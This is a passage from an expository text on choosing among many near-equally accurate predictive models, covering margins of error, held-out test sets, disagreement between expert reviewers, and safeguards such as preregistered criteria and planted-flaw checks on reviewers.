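The margin grows slowly with $N$ because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. It is also a worst case, because good trees often make the same mistakes. Their scores therefore tend to be too high or too low together, and the luckiest tree stands out less than it would among independent models.

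The margin of error grows only when the same cases are used both to choose the model and to measure its accuracy. An expert who picks one of 1,365 trees by reading them, without seeing any results on the 1,000 cases, can't favour a tree that did well on those cases by chance. The margin is then 4.3 points, the same as for a single tree. If the expert has seen the scores or individual errors, it can be up to 7.4 points.

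A final test set that nobody has used before removes the extra margin of error that comes from choosing among many models. The analyst opens it only after the choice is made, so there is one model to test and $N = 1$, however the expert chose it. Setting cases aside for this test can be worthwhile even when data are scarce. If the analyst uses 500 of the 1,000 cases for choosing and keeps 500 for the final test, the margin is 6.1 points, which is still smaller than 7.4. But the final test set works only once, because if the expert dislikes the score and goes back for another tree, the set has become part of the choice.

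A margin of 4.3 points is also wider than many tolerances, so a single score can't show that the expert's model is better than its rivals. Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases where they disagree affect the result. Even then, if they disagree on 10% of cases and one is two points more accurate, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,000 cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* made this kind of formal comparison among 50 near-equal models and found that two were inferior to the best one, though neither had stood out from the rest before.

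### When experts disagree

Participants in the VMS study disagreed even about what counts as a flaw. When a model gave weight to the same measurement at several hours, two participants considered this a strength and two a weakness. The data scientists who used GAM Changer disagreed about the curve for people with little debt. Hegselmann and colleagues doubted that another team would have removed the same curves as their own team did.

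A hospital could test how much an edited model depends on its reviewers by having two teams review the same model separately and counting the curves that both remove. Hegselmann's team removed 18 of 85 curves. A second team picking 18 at random would have matched about four of them. If two teams share only four or five curves, the edited model depends mostly on who reviewed it. A large overlap would be reassuring but not conclusive, since doctors with similar training can make the same mistake.

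Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, propose keeping several models and showing users every model's answer, like advice from several experts. They warn that conflicting answers can confuse people and erode their trust, and expect even experts to find a whole Rashomon set daunting. This is a position paper without user data, so there is little evidence for either the benefit or the risk.

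When two experts prefer different trees, an analyst can first check how often the trees' predictions differ. If the predictions match for 99% of patients, the analyst can use either tree for now. If they differ more, the analyst can filter the list for trees that meet both experts' requirements. For example, one requirement might leave 33 trees and the other 60, with five trees in both groups. If no tree meets both requirements, the experts have to say what they disagree about. New data can help if they disagree about whether a risk rises with age, but not if one minds false alarms more and the other minds missed cases more. In that case, whoever is responsible for the decision has to choose.

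### Safeguards

Liu and Yang's procedure is a good example of how to limit bias in choosing a model. They fixed the rules for judging the audits before they trained any model, and they fixed the planted flaws and the instructions before the first audit. They list seven changes made before the audits began and two later deviations, and they mark every analysis they added after seeing the results. An expert and an analyst can do the same by writing down the requirements, the tolerance and the final test before they look at the list of models.

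This can't be an absolute rule. The physician who edited the sepsis model objected to the dip at 103°F after seeing it on the curve, and might never have thought of it beforehand. Such a requirement should be recorded as a later addition, and the best way to test it is on data that nobody has looked at yet.

Recording reasons is of limited use, because people can find a reason for almost anything. The remark about widows and inheritance fits the curve but predicts nothing else, whereas the physician's explanation of the dip also implies that many children with that temperature received sepsis treatment later. A recorded reason should therefore include a prediction that would fail if the reason were wrong.

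An independent reviewer should see several candidates in random order, without knowing which one the first expert chose or why. The hospital can also test its reviewers by adding a few copies with planted flaws, as Liu and Yang did with Astra. A reviewer who misses most of these has probably missed real flaws too.
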